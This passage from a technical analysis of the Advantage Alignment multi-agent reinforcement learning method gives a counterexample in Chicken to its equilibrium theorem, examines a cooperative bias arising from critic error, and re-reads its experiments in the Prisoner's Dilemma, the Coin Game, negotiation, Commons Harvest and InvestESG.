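for every action $a^j$ that the co-player takes. The proof then sets the co-player's advantage in the update to zero, so the added term vanishes. The agent's own term vanishes for the same reason.

The lemma is correct, but it concerns an advantage averaged over the agent's action. The update uses the advantage of the joint action. To find the expected effect of the agent's action $a^i$, one has to average over the co-player's action instead:

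$$\mathbb{E}_{a^j\sim\pi^j}\big[A^j(s,a^i,a^j)\big].$$

This average can be nonzero. In equilibrium, the co-player cannot gain by changing its own action, but the agent's action can still help or harm the co-player.

### A counterexample in Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs that Lee and colleagues use, there is an equilibrium in which both swerve half the time. Against such a co-player, swerving earns 3 or 1 and going straight earns 4 or 0, so both average 2. The advantages are:

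| Agent, co-player | Payoffs | Agent's advantage | Co-player's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | +1 | +1 |
| swerve, straight | 1, 4 | −1 | +2 |
| straight, swerve | 4, 1 | +2 | −1 |
| straight, straight | 0, 0 | −2 | −2 |

The agent's own advantage averages zero for both of its actions, as the lemma requires. But the co-player's advantage averages +1.5 when the agent swerves and −1.5 when it goes straight. If the agents remember the previous round $s$, the push towards swerving is therefore

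$$3\,\beta\gamma\,\big(\gamma A(s)+b\big).$$

With a correct critic and the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as before, this is +0.73 after both swerved, −0.73 after only the agent swerved, +1.46 after only the co-player swerved, and −1.46 after a crash. The agents are in equilibrium and their advantages are exact, yet the update changes their policies, so the theorem is false as stated.

In Chicken, the update makes each agent copy the co-player's last move. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no selfish push opposes this, so reciprocity emerges without a cooperative bias and at any positive $\beta$. Reciprocity does not always help, because if both agents learned to copy each other perfectly, they would keep crashing after a crash, just as they would keep swerving after both had swerved.

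For agents without memory, the four pushes average out to zero at $b=0$, and the equilibrium survives in expectation. A cooperative bias moves them away from it. If both agents have the same policy and put a constant weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 0.5 on each other's rewards, the pushes balance when they swerve with probability

$$q = \frac{1+4\kappa}{2+2\kappa}.$$

In Chicken, agents swerve 64% of the time at $\kappa = 0.1$ and earn 2.37 each instead of 2. At $\kappa = 0.5$ or more, they always swerve and earn 3 each. When the bias fades, memoryless agents drift back to swerving half the time if they share one policy and still explore a little.

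### Deterministic equilibria

The theorem's conclusion does hold for deterministic equilibria. Only one joint action occurs in each state that the agents reach, so its advantage equals the average advantage, which must be zero. But this makes the expected gradient zero for any deterministic policies, in equilibrium or not, including those of two agents that always cooperate even though each could gain by defecting.

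A more informative test is whether agents return to the equilibrium if they still explore a little. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves that deterministic equilibria generally attract nearby policies under ordinary policy gradients. The result covers games with finitely many states and actions in which each player's policy depends only on the current state.

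For Advantage Alignment, the answer can depend on the critic. Suppose both agents almost always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating once costs the agent 1 and gives the co-player 4. The past advantages from mutual defection are zero, so $W$ averages $b$ and the push towards cooperating after DD is

$$-1 + 4\,\beta\gamma\, b = -1 + 1.08\,b.$$

With a correct critic, this equals the selfish push of −1, and the agents keep defecting. If $b$ exceeds 0.93, they start to cooperate and leave the equilibrium. The cooperative bias can therefore help agents escape mutual defection only by violating the property the theorem claims. This does not formally contradict the theorem, which assumes correct advantages.

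Even at $b=0$, the agents' responses to rare mistakes can change. If the co-player cooperates by accident, the agent's advantage for that round is +4, which produces a push of +2.9 towards cooperating in return. Once each agent reciprocates more than 28% of the time, an agent gains by cooperating first, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Because accidental cooperation is rare, the agents learn to reciprocate very slowly and may stop exploring before they reach that threshold.

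Learning algorithms often fail to settle on a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that only strict equilibria, in which each player has a unique best response, can be stable and attracting under a broad family of learning rules called follow the regularized leader. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) shows that strict equilibria are stable and attracting with high probability, even when players have only partial information. Two ordinary learners in Chicken would thus be unlikely to settle on swerving half the time.

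Those results apply to players who learn separately, but Advantage Alignment usually trains agents in self-play. If two selfish, memoryless agents share one policy and swerve with probability $q$, their push towards swerving is $1-2q$. This is positive when $q < 1/2$ and negative when $q > 1/2$, so they converge to the mixed equilibrium at $q = 1/2$. Self-play can therefore lead selfish agents to the same equilibrium that Advantage Alignment agents with memory would move away from.

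## Experiments with small networks and in Commons Harvest

A cooperative bias makes an agent help any co-player, while the zero-mean term makes its help depend on how well the agent has done. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in four games for their 2024 paper, before they described the bias, and did not measure $b$ in any of them. The only evidence about the two parts is therefore how the trained agents treat different partners.

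### The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

The agents played 16 rounds and could respond to the whole history of play. Their co-players came from a store of up to 10,000 earlier versions of the agent. Averaged over 10 random seeds, the agents' probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round were close to those of tit-for-tat.

This result does not separate the effects of the two parts. The exact calculations suggest that both are needed, because the zero-mean term makes the agent's move depend on the co-player's and, at $\beta = 0.3$, a positive bias makes cooperation start from even play. The final policy doesn't show what $b$ was during training. The store of earlier versions may also have helped, because the zero-mean term only has an effect if some histories are better for the agent than others, and a mix of old and new partners produces both better and worse histories.

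Lee and colleagues tried six times to reproduce this result for a tournament of opponent-shaping methods, without success. Duque and colleagues had published neither the code nor the payoffs for this experiment, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code with the published settings. They trained three agents with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, and three with each of those payoffs raised by 1.5. They had set the criteria for success in advance.

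The choice of payoffs may matter. When the critic starts near zero, the first set produces a competitive bias at even play and the second produces none. Raising the payoffs by 3, which Lee and colleagues did not try, would have produced a cooperative bias. If the original experiment used mostly positive payoffs, the critic's starting error could explain why one team found tit-for-tat and the other did not. Testing this would take only six more runs with higher payoffs.

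The shared code or the strictness of the checks could also be to blame, since LOQA itself passed its check in only one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code. Small details also matter a lot for these methods. Another entrant, Reciprocator, passed in eight of eight runs with its released code and in none of eight with the formula in its paper.

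Lee and colleagues excluded both Advantage Alignment and LOQA from the tournament. Their own method, DUOS, came first across five games. It is a neural network trained to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match. On a scale where 1 means the best score in every game, DUOS averaged 0.82. SHAPER and M-FOS, which train networks to steer a co-player's learning over many episodes, averaged 0.71 and 0.61, and an independent learner averaged 0.39.

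### The Coin Game league

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a three-by-three grid on which coins of either colour appear. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, and an agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Duque and colleagues give this penalty as 3, but their results fit a penalty of 2. If two agents take every coin they can, each gets half of the coins and loses half of its own colour to the other. With a penalty of $p$, a coin is then worth

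$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac{p}{4}$$

to each agent on average. This is zero for $p = 2$ and −0.25 for $p = 3$, and the paper reports 0.00 for two agents that always defect, meaning that they take coins of both colours.

The league paired 10 seeds of each method with 10 seeds of every other method, with all policies fixed. Two Advantage Alignment agents each earned 0.28 per step, compared with 0.35 for two agents that only take their own coins. LOQA agents earned 0.30 with each other, and agents trained with POLA, the method of *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, earned 0.19.

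Against a constant defector, the Advantage Alignment agents lost 0.08 per step and the defector gained 0.15. They did slightly worse than another defector would have, but much better than a constant cooperator, which lost 0.27 while the defector gained 0.63. Against Advantage Alignment, a constant cooperator earned 0.31, about twice the defector's 0.15. The agents thus made cooperation more rewarding than defection for the co-player, which is the purpose of opponent shaping and which a cooperative bias alone would not achieve.

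M-FOS did badly in this league, scoring −0.01 against itself and −0.42 against the defector. The format probably put it at a disadvantage, since it is designed to adapt its play from one episode to the next. In the Coin Game of Lee and colleagues, where agents keep adapting for 16 episodes, M-FOS came second of five.

An early cooperative bias in this game could have come from playing against stored earlier versions of the agent. A constant defector earns 0.53 per step from a random agent, so an agent that has learned to grab coins could earn more from its near-random predecessors. Its critic would then lag behind, and $b$ would be positive before any cooperation had begun. In strict self-play, two random agents average zero, so a critic that starts near zero is already right on average. Two constant defectors also average zero, so learning to grab more coins does not raise returns. Returns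 go up only once the agents leave some of each other's coins alone. Without the stored versions, this would be good evidence that cooperation can start without a bias.

### Masking the four sign cases

One ablation comes closer to separating the two parts. Duque and colleagues retrained the Coin Game agents with some of the four sign cases masked. The added term was zero whenever the agent's past advantages and the co-player's present advantage had a masked combination of signs. The table gives these agents' rewards per step. The last two columns list the agent's own reward first, then its partner's.

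| Masked cases | With a copy of itself | With a constant cooperator | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full method) | 0.28 | 0.35, 0.31 | −0.08, 0.15 |
| Vengeful | 0.12 | 0.43, 0.13 | −0.09, 0.16 |
| Spiteful | 0.10 | 0.47, 0.05 | −0.08, 0.16 |
| Vengeful and spiteful | 0.13 | 0.46, 0.08 | −0.09, 0.19 |
| Empathetic | 0.03 | 0.58, −0.18 | −0.02, 0.04 |
| Cooperative and empathetic | 0.00 | 0.62, −0.26 | −0.01, 0.01 |

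Masking the vengeful and spiteful cases together removes all negative weights, which amounts to replacing $W$ with $\max(W, 0)$. The mean of the new weight satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(W,0)] \ge \max(b, 0),$$

so for a given distribution of $W$ the mask can only increase the average weight on the co-player's interests. If the average were what made the agents cooperate, they should have cooperated at least as well as before. Instead, their reward with copies of themselves fell by more than half, from 0.28 to 0.13. Nor had they become too generous, because they took far more from a constant cooperator than the full method did.

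This is probably because agents without negative weights have less incentive to punish. In self-play, taking the other's coin then has fewer consequences later, so the agents learn to take it. The partners' rewards support this explanation. A constant cooperator earned more than a constant defector against the full method, but less against every masked variant.

However, the agents' protection against constant defectors does not seem to come from punishment. All three variants without vengeful or spiteful cases lost about as much to the defector as the full method, 0.08 or 0.09 per step. An agent that seeks coins for itself will compete for them even if it does not punish.

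Masking the cooperative and empathetic cases leaves only negative weights, so the average weight cannot be positive. The resulting agents were almost indistinguishable from constant defectors, as expected from a competitive bias. Masking the empathetic case alone had nearly the same effect. In this game, the main way to harm a co-player is to take its coin, and the empathetic case discourages this when things have gone well for the agent. No variant masked only the cooperative case, so its separate contribution is unknown.

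The single masks are harder to interpret than the double ones because they keep only the co-player's gains or only its losses for one sign of $W$. All the variants seem to have used a $\beta$ chosen for the full method, and the league results are given as averages without their spread. Still, the drop from 0.28 to 0.13 is the best evidence in the paper that the variation in $W$ matters and a positive average is not enough.

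### The negotiation game

In the negotiation game, two agents repeatedly divide several types of items. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other, and both know these values. For each item, the agents simultaneously make proposals $p_a$ and $p_o$ between 0 and 5, and an agent that values the item at $v_a$ receives

$$r_a = \frac{p_a\, v_a}{\max(5,\; p_a + p_o)}.$$

A constant defector always proposes 5. Two defectors split every item evenly, so each gets 2.5 from an item it values highly and 0.5 from any other, an average of 1.5. The league results list this as 0.30, so rewards there appear to be divided by 5. A constant cooperator proposes 5 only for the items it values more. Duque and colleagues write that it proposes 1 for the others, but the reported rewards match proposals of 0.

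The table shows the league results, again with 10 seeds per trained method and the agent's own reward first.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a constant cooperator | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.55 |
| Constant defector | 0.30 | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| PPO, own rewards | 0.30 | 0.53, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| PPO, summed rewards | 0.36 | 0.46, 0.38 | 0.26, 0.41 |
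| Advantage Alignment | 0.35 | 0.44, 0.39 | 0.28, 0.34 |

Advantage Alignment did better than ordinary PPO but achieved only a quarter of the possible gain from 0.30 to 0.50, even though the paper describes the dilemma as solved. Agents trained on summed rewards achieved 30% of that gain, although they had no incentive to defect. Something other than incentives must have held both methods back, perhaps the difficulty of learning continuous proposals.

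Advantage Alignment agents favored cooperators over defectors more than agents trained on summed rewards did. Against a constant defector, a constant cooperator earns 0.25 and another constant defector earns 0.30. Agents trained on summed rewards raised these earnings by 0.13 and 0.11, so they gave almost as much to the defector as to the cooperator. Selfish PPO agents exploited this, earning 0.40 against them compared with 0.30 against each other. Advantage Alignment agents raised the cooperator's earnings by 0.14 and the defector's by only 0.04.

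The zero-mean term should produce this selective behaviour, which a fixed weight on the co-player's reward does not explain. The behaviour also changed which strategy earned the most. Against Advantage Alignment, the constant cooperator earned 0.39 and the defector 0.34, while against the summed-reward agents, the defector earned 0.41 and the cooperator 0.38.

The same numbers also leave plenty of room for a cooperative bias. Whatever the partner does, cooperating costs an agent 0.05 and gives the partner 0.25. An agent therefore gains from unconditional cooperation once its weight $\kappa$ on the partner's reward exceeds 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Rewards in this game are never negative, so a critic that starts near zero is too low. With random proposals, the average reward is about 0.3 on the league's scale. If the critic predicts zero and the agents use single TD errors, the variant of the weight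 that divides by $1+t$ approaches the same value, and at the paper's $\beta = 3$ this gives

$$\kappa \approx 3 \times 0.3 = 0.9.$$

If training used the undivided rewards, $\kappa$ would be five times as large. The starting error alone could therefore have pushed the agents towards cooperation early on, while the zero-mean term made them selective. In a sample episode from the paper, two trained agents defect at first and gradually start to cooperate. Both parts of the added term are zero at the first step and can grow afterwards, so this pattern isn't evidence for one part over the other.

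Training was also unstable, so Duque and colleagues could not use the final agents and instead chose the checkpoint with the best return from each run. They suspect that the instability begins when the proposals concentrate near the maximum of 5. Choosing the best checkpoints hides whether cooperation lasts, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence about the bias. A cooperative bias should fade as the critic catches up. If the agents relied on it, cooperation should decline later in training, and the best checkpoint would come from before that decline.

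### Seven agents in Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest Open is a much larger test from Melting Pot, a collection of games for evaluating groups of learning agents. Seven agents collect apples, worth 1 point each, from six bushes. An eaten apple grows back only if there are other apples nearby, so agents that pick a bush clean destroy it. Apples tend to grow back sooner when more are nearby. The agents see only the pixels around them, and they can zap each other.

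Duque and colleagues used the PPO version of the method with a transformer network. During training, five copies of the current agent played with two earlier versions. In the evaluation, five copies played with two selfish exploiters, and the score was based only on the average reward of the five copies. A score of 0 corresponds to a random agent and 1 to an exploiter trained for a billion steps, although the paper's table lists an exploiter at 0.83.

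The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.78 and 1.48 in the two test scenarios, an average of 1.63. Ordinary PPO averaged 0.94 and PPO with summed rewards averaged 0.39. No other method in the comparison scored above 0.94, including versions of two standard algorithms with rewards that encourage cooperation. In frames from one scenario, the Advantage Alignment agents kept two bushes alive for longer than either PPO group.

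The score of 1.63 comes from the best of 10 seeds, evaluated 100 times, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest. Repeating the evaluation makes that agent's score more precise but does not show how well a typical run does. If scores across seeds follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For selection alone to explain the lead of 0.69 over ordinary PPO, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.45, assuming the PPO score is from a typical run. That would be a large spread, but the paper does not report the other nine scores.

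The low score of summed-reward PPO shows that full reward sharing is a poor strategy when two of the seven players are exploiters. A cooperative bias with $\kappa = 1$ therefore cannot by itself explain the success of Advantage Alignment, but a smaller bias still could. An agent that counts its co-players' rewards at a tenth of its own might leave enough apples for the bushes to survive without giving up much of its own reward. The comparison includes no PPO agents with a small fixed weight on the others' rewards. Testing several such weights would show how much a constant $\kappa$ can achieve without the zero-mean term.

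The settings for this game also include advantage normalisation. This removed most of the cooperative bias if the program centred each agent's advantages before summing them in $W$, but not if it centred only the transformed advantage. The paper does not specify the order, so the method's most impressive result could be evidence for or against the importance of the bias.

### Changing the alignment weight

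Duque and colleagues also varied $\beta$ in Commons Harvest, again training 10 seeds for each value. At $\beta = 0.5$, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At $\beta = 1$, the agents guarded their own bushes, eating from them with moderate restraint and zapping anyone who came near. At $\beta = 2$, most runs produced agents that rotated along fixed paths and ate only some of the apples on each bush. This policy had the highest joint return of the three, but greedy agents could exploit it, and it did poorly in the evaluation.

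The agent that scored 1.63 was one of the bush guards. The score counted only the rewards of the five copies, so keeping the two exploiters away from the apples improved it. It therefore partly measures how well the agents defend territory. A different policy came closest to cooperation among all players.

Raising $\beta$ strengthens both parts of the added term, so this ablation cannot directly separate their effects. The exploitability at $\beta = 2$ nevertheless suggests a positive bias. In the exact calculations for the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with a correct critic never started to cooperate after the co-player had defected, however large $\beta$ was, but agents with a positive bias did once $\kappa$ was large enough. If the same holds in Commons Harvest, agents that show restraint towards greedy players have a positive $b$, and doubling $\beta$ has doubled the effect of $b$.

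But Commons Harvest differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in ways that could make agents exploitable even without a bias. An agent applies the same weight $W$ to all six co-players, so it cannot reward five of them and punish the sixth. Its network also receives only the most recent steps, 15 according to the appendix and 30 according to the main text, so an offence may no longer be in its input when the agent could respond. The zero-mean term therefore can't produce retaliation that reliably targets the offender, and making it stronger would not help much against two exploiters in a group of seven.

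## Credit assignment among many agents and the InvestESG market simulation

Credit assignment, or working out whose action produced a gain and when, is hard in a game with as many players as Commons Harvest. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a warehouse where agents earn a collective reward for moving objects. Agents A, B and C carry a fridge together while agent D does nothing, and all four get the reward.

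A policy gradient that uses this reward makes D more likely to do nothing in future. The error is random rather than systematic, because at other times the carriers succeed while D is busy, or fail while D is idle. Over many episodes, D's credit approaches its true effect on the reward, but because of the noise, D needs many more episodes to learn what its actions are worth.

Credit also has to reach the right moment. GAE handles this, but it does nothing to separate the agents.

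### How Advantage Alignment divides credit

The added term gives an agent credit or blame for whatever happened to its co-players at the same step, even if other agents or chance caused it. The past-advantage weight $W$ only scales this credit or blame.

The cooperative bias gives the agent the same share $\kappa$ of its co-players' gains in every state, while the zero-mean term varies that share with the agent's past luck. Even if the warehouse rewarded each carrier separately, D would get credit for standing idle while the others succeeded, and more credit after a lucky streak of its own.

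The share also depends on the agent's critic. An agent whose critic underestimates more gives more weight to its co-players' gains, even if it influences those co-players no more than other agents do.

### The cost in noise

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much noise the added term brings. Let both players cooperate half the time, with $\beta = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and correct critics. The agent's own advantage takes the values 0.75, −2.25, 2.75 and −1.25 equally often, so its variance is about 3.7. The weight $W$ adds up many such advantages with shrinking discounts, which gives

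$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = 3.69 \times \frac{0.81}{1-0.81} \approx 15.7.$$

The co-player's present advantage is independent of $W$ and also has variance 3.69. The added term therefore has variance

$$(\beta\gamma)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\,\mathrm{Var}(A^2) = 0.27^2 \times 15.7 \times 3.69 \approx 4.2,$$

which is more than that of the agent's own advantage. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the transformed advantage has a variance of about 7.9. The plain sum of the two players' advantages has a variance of only 2.25, because when one player exploits the other, the gain and the loss partly cancel.

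A counterfactual baseline reduces the noise further. It compares the team's result with what the team could have expected if one agent had chosen differently and everyone else had acted the same. The best-known version is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which uses the advantage

$$A^{i}_{\mathrm{COMA}}(s,\mathbf a) = Q(s,\mathbf a) - \sum_{a'} \pi^i(a'\mid s)\, Q\big(s,(a',\mathbf a^{-i})\big),$$

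where $Q$ is the team's action value and $\mathbf a^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. If the co-player cooperates, the team earns 6 when the agent cooperates and 5 when it defects, so the agent's advantage is +0.5 or −0.5. If the co-player defects, the team earns 5 or 2 and the advantage is +1.5 or −1.5. The co-player's choice no longer shifts the agent's credit up or down. As Zhao and Xie show, the expected gradient stays the same because the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action.

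The following table gives each method's gradient with respect to the log-odds of cooperating, for an agent without memory. A positive value means that the agent learns to cooperate.

| Learning signal | Average gradient | Variance of a single estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Own advantage | −0.38 | 0.78 |
| Summed advantages | +0.50 | 0.31 |
| Summed reward with counterfactual baseline | +0.50 | 0.06 |
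| Advantage Alignment, $b = 0$ | −0.38 | 1.84 |
| Advantage Alignment, $b = 3.7$ | +0.50 | 1.37 |

At $b = 3.7$, where $\kappa$ is 1, Advantage Alignment has the same average gradient as summed-reward training but more than four times the variance, so it makes credit assignment harder in this game.

More co-players add noise under both methods. If the advantages of $n-1$ co-players are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, summing them contributes $(n-1)\sigma^2$. Under Advantage Alignment, the contribution is

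$$\big(\kappa^2 + (\beta\gamma)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\big)\,(n-1)\,\sigma^2.$$

In the example, the second part of the bracket alone is 1.15, so the method is noisier than a full sum even when the average share $\kappa$ is zero. This noise scales with the square of $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ reduces it.

A method can also distinguish the agents' contributions well and still learn badly. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, had three agents fight a simulated battle in which one of them stopped moving with a probability of 5%. They measured how much lower that agent's advantage was than its teammates'. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which trains a central critic on the team's reward, gives every agent the same advantage and so showed no difference. COMA penalised the agent that stopped but had the lowest win rate of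 all the methods. Kim and colleagues attribute this to COMA's reliance on one-step estimates, which contain more of the critic's error. Their own method applies the counterfactual comparison over many steps. It penalised the agent most strongly and won more often.

### Whose rewards to include

An alternative to refining the baseline is to choose which agents' rewards enter each advantage. Independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent has its own policy, normally uses only the agent's own reward, while MAPPO uses the whole team's. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (Zhao and Li, 2026) argues that in a cooperative game, each agent's advantage should include exactly the rewards that depend on that agent's action. Leaving out one of these rewards biases the gradient, and including any other reward only adds noise.

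One test used a game with 20 agents on a ring, where one action benefits the agent that takes it but harms the next two agents. Agents that learned only from their own rewards reached a team return of −159, while those that also counted their neighbours' rewards reached +158. The opposite problem appeared in a simulation of 196 traffic signals, where signals that learned from the total reward of the whole network hardly improved. Vehicles waited 969 seconds on average, compared with 259 to 298 seconds when each signal counted only its own reward or those of nearby signals.

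The word "exactly" is too strong, because counting the rewards of an agent that is only slightly affected may add more noise than information. In three of the four small games in the paper, agents did best when they counted only their own rewards or those of their nearest neighbours, even though their actions also affected agents further away.

A partial weight can do better than either including or excluding a reward. Let $G$ be the true gradient of the co-players' total return with respect to one of the agent's parameters, and let $v$ be the variance of its estimate. If the agent multiplies the estimate by $\kappa$, the expected squared error is

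$$(1-\kappa)^2 G^2 + \kappa^2 v, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \kappa = \frac{G^2}{G^2+v}.$$

A noisier estimate should get less weight. This is a possible argument for a cooperative bias below 1, which could guide agents towards the common good with less noise than a full sum. But Advantage Alignment does not choose $\kappa$ by this rule. Its bias depends on the critic's error, and the zero-mean term adds more noise.

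### The InvestESG simulation

The largest test of Advantage Alignment against summed rewards uses *InvestESG*, a simulated economy that Hou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built to study rules that make companies disclose their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. An episode runs from 2021 to 2120 in yearly steps. By default, five companies have \$10 trillion each and three investors have \$16 trillion each, for a total of \$98 trillion.

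Every year, each investor picks a set of companies and divides its capital equally among them. Each company then decides what share $u$ of its capital to spend on mitigation, meaning cuts in emissions. Its capital $K$ changes to

$$K' = (1-u)(1+g)(1-XL)\,K,$$

where $g$ is a growth rate of 10%, $X$ is the number of climate events that year and $L$ is the fraction of capital that a company loses per event. There can be up to three events, namely extreme heat, heavy rain and drought. The probability of event $e$ in year $t$ is

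$$P^e_t = P^e_0 + \frac{\mu_e\, t}{1+\alpha\lambda_e U_t}.$$

Here $U_t$ is the total that all companies have spent on mitigation so far, $\mu_e$ sets how fast the risk rises, and $\lambda_e$ sets how effective mitigation is. Duque and colleagues added the factor $\alpha$, which is 1 in the original simulation. The probability of at least one event starts at 0.48 and reaches 0.97 by 2100 if nobody mitigates. Mitigation can slow this rise but cannot bring the risk below 0.48.

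Hou and colleagues trained IPPO agents, each on its own reward. Publishing ESG scores had little effect when investors cared only about profit. When investors also valued the scores, companies spent more on mitigation, and the market ended up with less climate risk and more wealth. Companies also mitigated more when they could observe the current climate risk, even without investors. Each result comes from three seeds, and the climate events used the same random numbers in every training episode. The simulation also has options for greenwashing and for protecting a company against climate damage, but Duque and colleagues left both off.

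### When mitigation becomes a dilemma

When Duque and colleagues let the climate events vary from episode to episode, they found that the original simulation was hardly a dilemma. Even investors who cared almost exclusively about ESG scores barely changed the market's final wealth. The supposedly cooperative policy, in which every company spent 0.5% of its capital on mitigation each year, led to a final wealth of about 3,500, compared with about 4,000 for trained PPO agents.

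Mitigation has to be effective enough to benefit the group but not so effective that each company would pay for it alone. A simplified calculation shows how wide this range is. Suppose nobody has mitigated yet, there is at most one event a year, and each dollar of mitigation lowers its probability $P$ by $p'$. Spending a little on mitigation raises a company's own expected capital in the next year if

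$$L\,p'\,K_i > 1-PL,$$

and it raises the total capital of all companies if

$$L\,p'\sum_j K_j > 1-PL.$$

The left-hand side of each condition is the avoided damage, and the right-hand side is the cost. With five equal companies, the group benefits at one fifth of the effectiveness that a single company would need to benefit. Between these two thresholds, the companies face a social dilemma. Duque and colleagues prove that such a range also exists when later years count, if investors never move their money.

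Their proof does not give the range for the full simulation, so they tested $\alpha$ at 1, 50, 70 and 100. They chose 70 because, at that value, agents with different ESG incentives differed most clearly and stronger incentives led to more wealth.

It is less clear that selfish companies have no reason to mitigate at this value. With only one company and one investor, PPO agents began to mitigate much more at an $\alpha$ of about 30. The climate risk depends on $\alpha$ times the amount spent, so a company with half the capital needs twice the $\alpha$. If the single company had the default starting capital, it managed \$26 trillion including the investor's money. Each of the five companies in the full simulation would manage about \$19.6 trillion, which puts the selfish threshold at about

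$$30 \times \frac{26}{19.6} \approx 40.$$

At $\alpha = 70$, a company would then mitigate for its own benefit. If the single company instead had the whole market's capital, the threshold would be about 150 and the dilemma would be real. The paper does not specify which case applies.

### What the agents learned

At $\alpha = 70$, Duque and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment without ESG incentives to PPO with and without them. Advantage Alignment produced the highest total wealth. Its companies reached the same final climate risk as the PPO companies but spent the least on mitigation. They spent when climate risk peaked and then stopped, while PPO companies without incentives spent erratically throughout the century.

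The selfish PPO companies spent more than the Advantage Alignment companies, which is strange for a social dilemma. Selfish companies should contribute too little to a common good, and a cooperative bias should make them contribute more. The gain in wealth seems to come largely from less waste and better timing, which would help even a single company with no one to cooperate with.

Inequality was also lower under Advantage Alignment. Investors spread their money almost evenly and the companies shared the cost of mitigation, whereas under PPO wealth gradually concentrated in a few companies. However, the Advantage Alignment companies all used one shared policy. All agents in InvestESG also receive the same observations, so a shared policy gives every company the same average spending unless its input also identifies the company. Without that identifier, the shared policy would make the companies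 equal under any learning rule.

To compare Advantage Alignment with summed rewards, Duque and colleagues varied the number of agents, starting with one company and one investor, then two of each, and so on. They kept the initial capital the same and trained 10 seeds per method. IPPO and MAPPO agents with summed rewards did well with up to two companies and two investors, but with more agents they settled on policies that produced lower total wealth. Advantage Alignment reached consistently high wealth with two or more of each, in tests with up to 10 agents by the paper's count. Hou and colleagues had run ordinary IPPO with as many as 25 companies and 25 investors, so the simulation allows much larger tests.

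Advantage Alignment did not find the same good solution with one company and one investor, where credit assignment is easiest. Its success with more agents may therefore depend on something that changes as companies are added, such as how much experience is used to train their shared policy.

### Why summed rewards may have failed

Duque and colleagues suggest that with more agents, credit assignment becomes harder and the critics receive noisier TD errors. This is plausible for summed rewards. Suppose $n$ equal companies divide a fixed amount of capital. Each company's mitigation then has only $1/n$ of the effect on the total, while the noise from climate events, which hit all companies at once, stays about the same. A company that learns on its own from the total reward therefore needs about $n^2$ times as many episodes to estimate its own effect equally well, or 25 times as many with five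 companies.

It doesn't explain why Advantage Alignment avoids the problem. When $\beta\gamma b = 1$, the biased part of Advantage Alignment gives agents the same signal as summed-reward training, apart from errors in the critics, and the same noise from other agents' actions and the climate. The difference in results must therefore come from the estimates, the zero-mean term or the experimental set-up.

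The estimates could differ because Advantage Alignment predicts each agent's reward separately, while the summed-reward agents predict the total. Separate predictions may be easier to learn, although MacGlashan and colleagues found the opposite in the simplest version of their single-agent method. The paper's settings also list a clip range of 10 for the value function, which normally limits how far the critic's predictions can move in one update. The same limit slows down a summed-reward critic more, because the total reward is larger than any one agent's reward.

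The weight $\kappa$ may also have been well below 1, which would reduce the noise. If the rewards are monetary, dividing the same capital among more companies shrinks each company's past advantages. Each company then gives less weight to each of its co-players, while summed-reward training keeps every weight at 1. A PPO agent with a small fixed weight on the others' rewards would have the same benefit, but the paper doesn't include one.

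The zero-mean term is a less likely explanation. In InvestESG, how well an agent has done so far depends heavily on the weather. After a year without climate events, $W$ tends to be high and the companies give more weight to each other's interests. After a disaster, they give less weight, even if every company mitigated as it should. The policies also have no memory, which limits reciprocity further.

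With the settings used here, GAE also adds the product of the agent's and its co-players' present advantages, with a weight of almost 1. Climate events affect all companies together, so this product is large in both unusually good and unusually bad years. It therefore rewards actions that make the companies' shared results more variable. The variance of a single event is highest when its probability is one half, so the term may favour mitigation when the risk is high and discourage it when the risk is low. It could also have contributed to spending at risk peaks, but nobody has tested this.

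### Differences in the set-up

The compared agents also differ in ways unrelated to the transformed advantage. Advantage Alignment used self-play, while each PPO agent had its own parameters. If $n$ companies share a policy, every episode provides $n$ estimates of how to improve it, and much of their noise averages out. In the example above, the number of episodes needed then grows roughly as $n$ instead of $n^2$, so with five companies, self-play alone cuts the required data to about a fifth.

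Duque and colleagues write that self-play made Advantage Alignment more stable but hurt PPO, so they compared the best version of each. This is a reasonable way to choose between complete systems, but it doesn't show what made one better. They don't report results for PPO with self-play or say whether they tried that combination with summed rewards, where pooling experience should help most.

PPO also made four passes over each batch of experience, while Advantage Alignment made one. More passes let the policy move further on the same data, which can make the policy less stable when the other agents are changing too. They also train the critic more. With only one pass, the critic may lag further behind, so this setting could itself have strengthened the cooperative bias.

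The network sizes are also uncertain, because the paper describes hidden layers of 256 neurons for both methods but its list of PPO settings gives 64. Duque and colleagues tuned $\beta$ and the discount on past advantages for the highest total wealth, which gave their method two additional settings to optimise.

### The unmeasured bias

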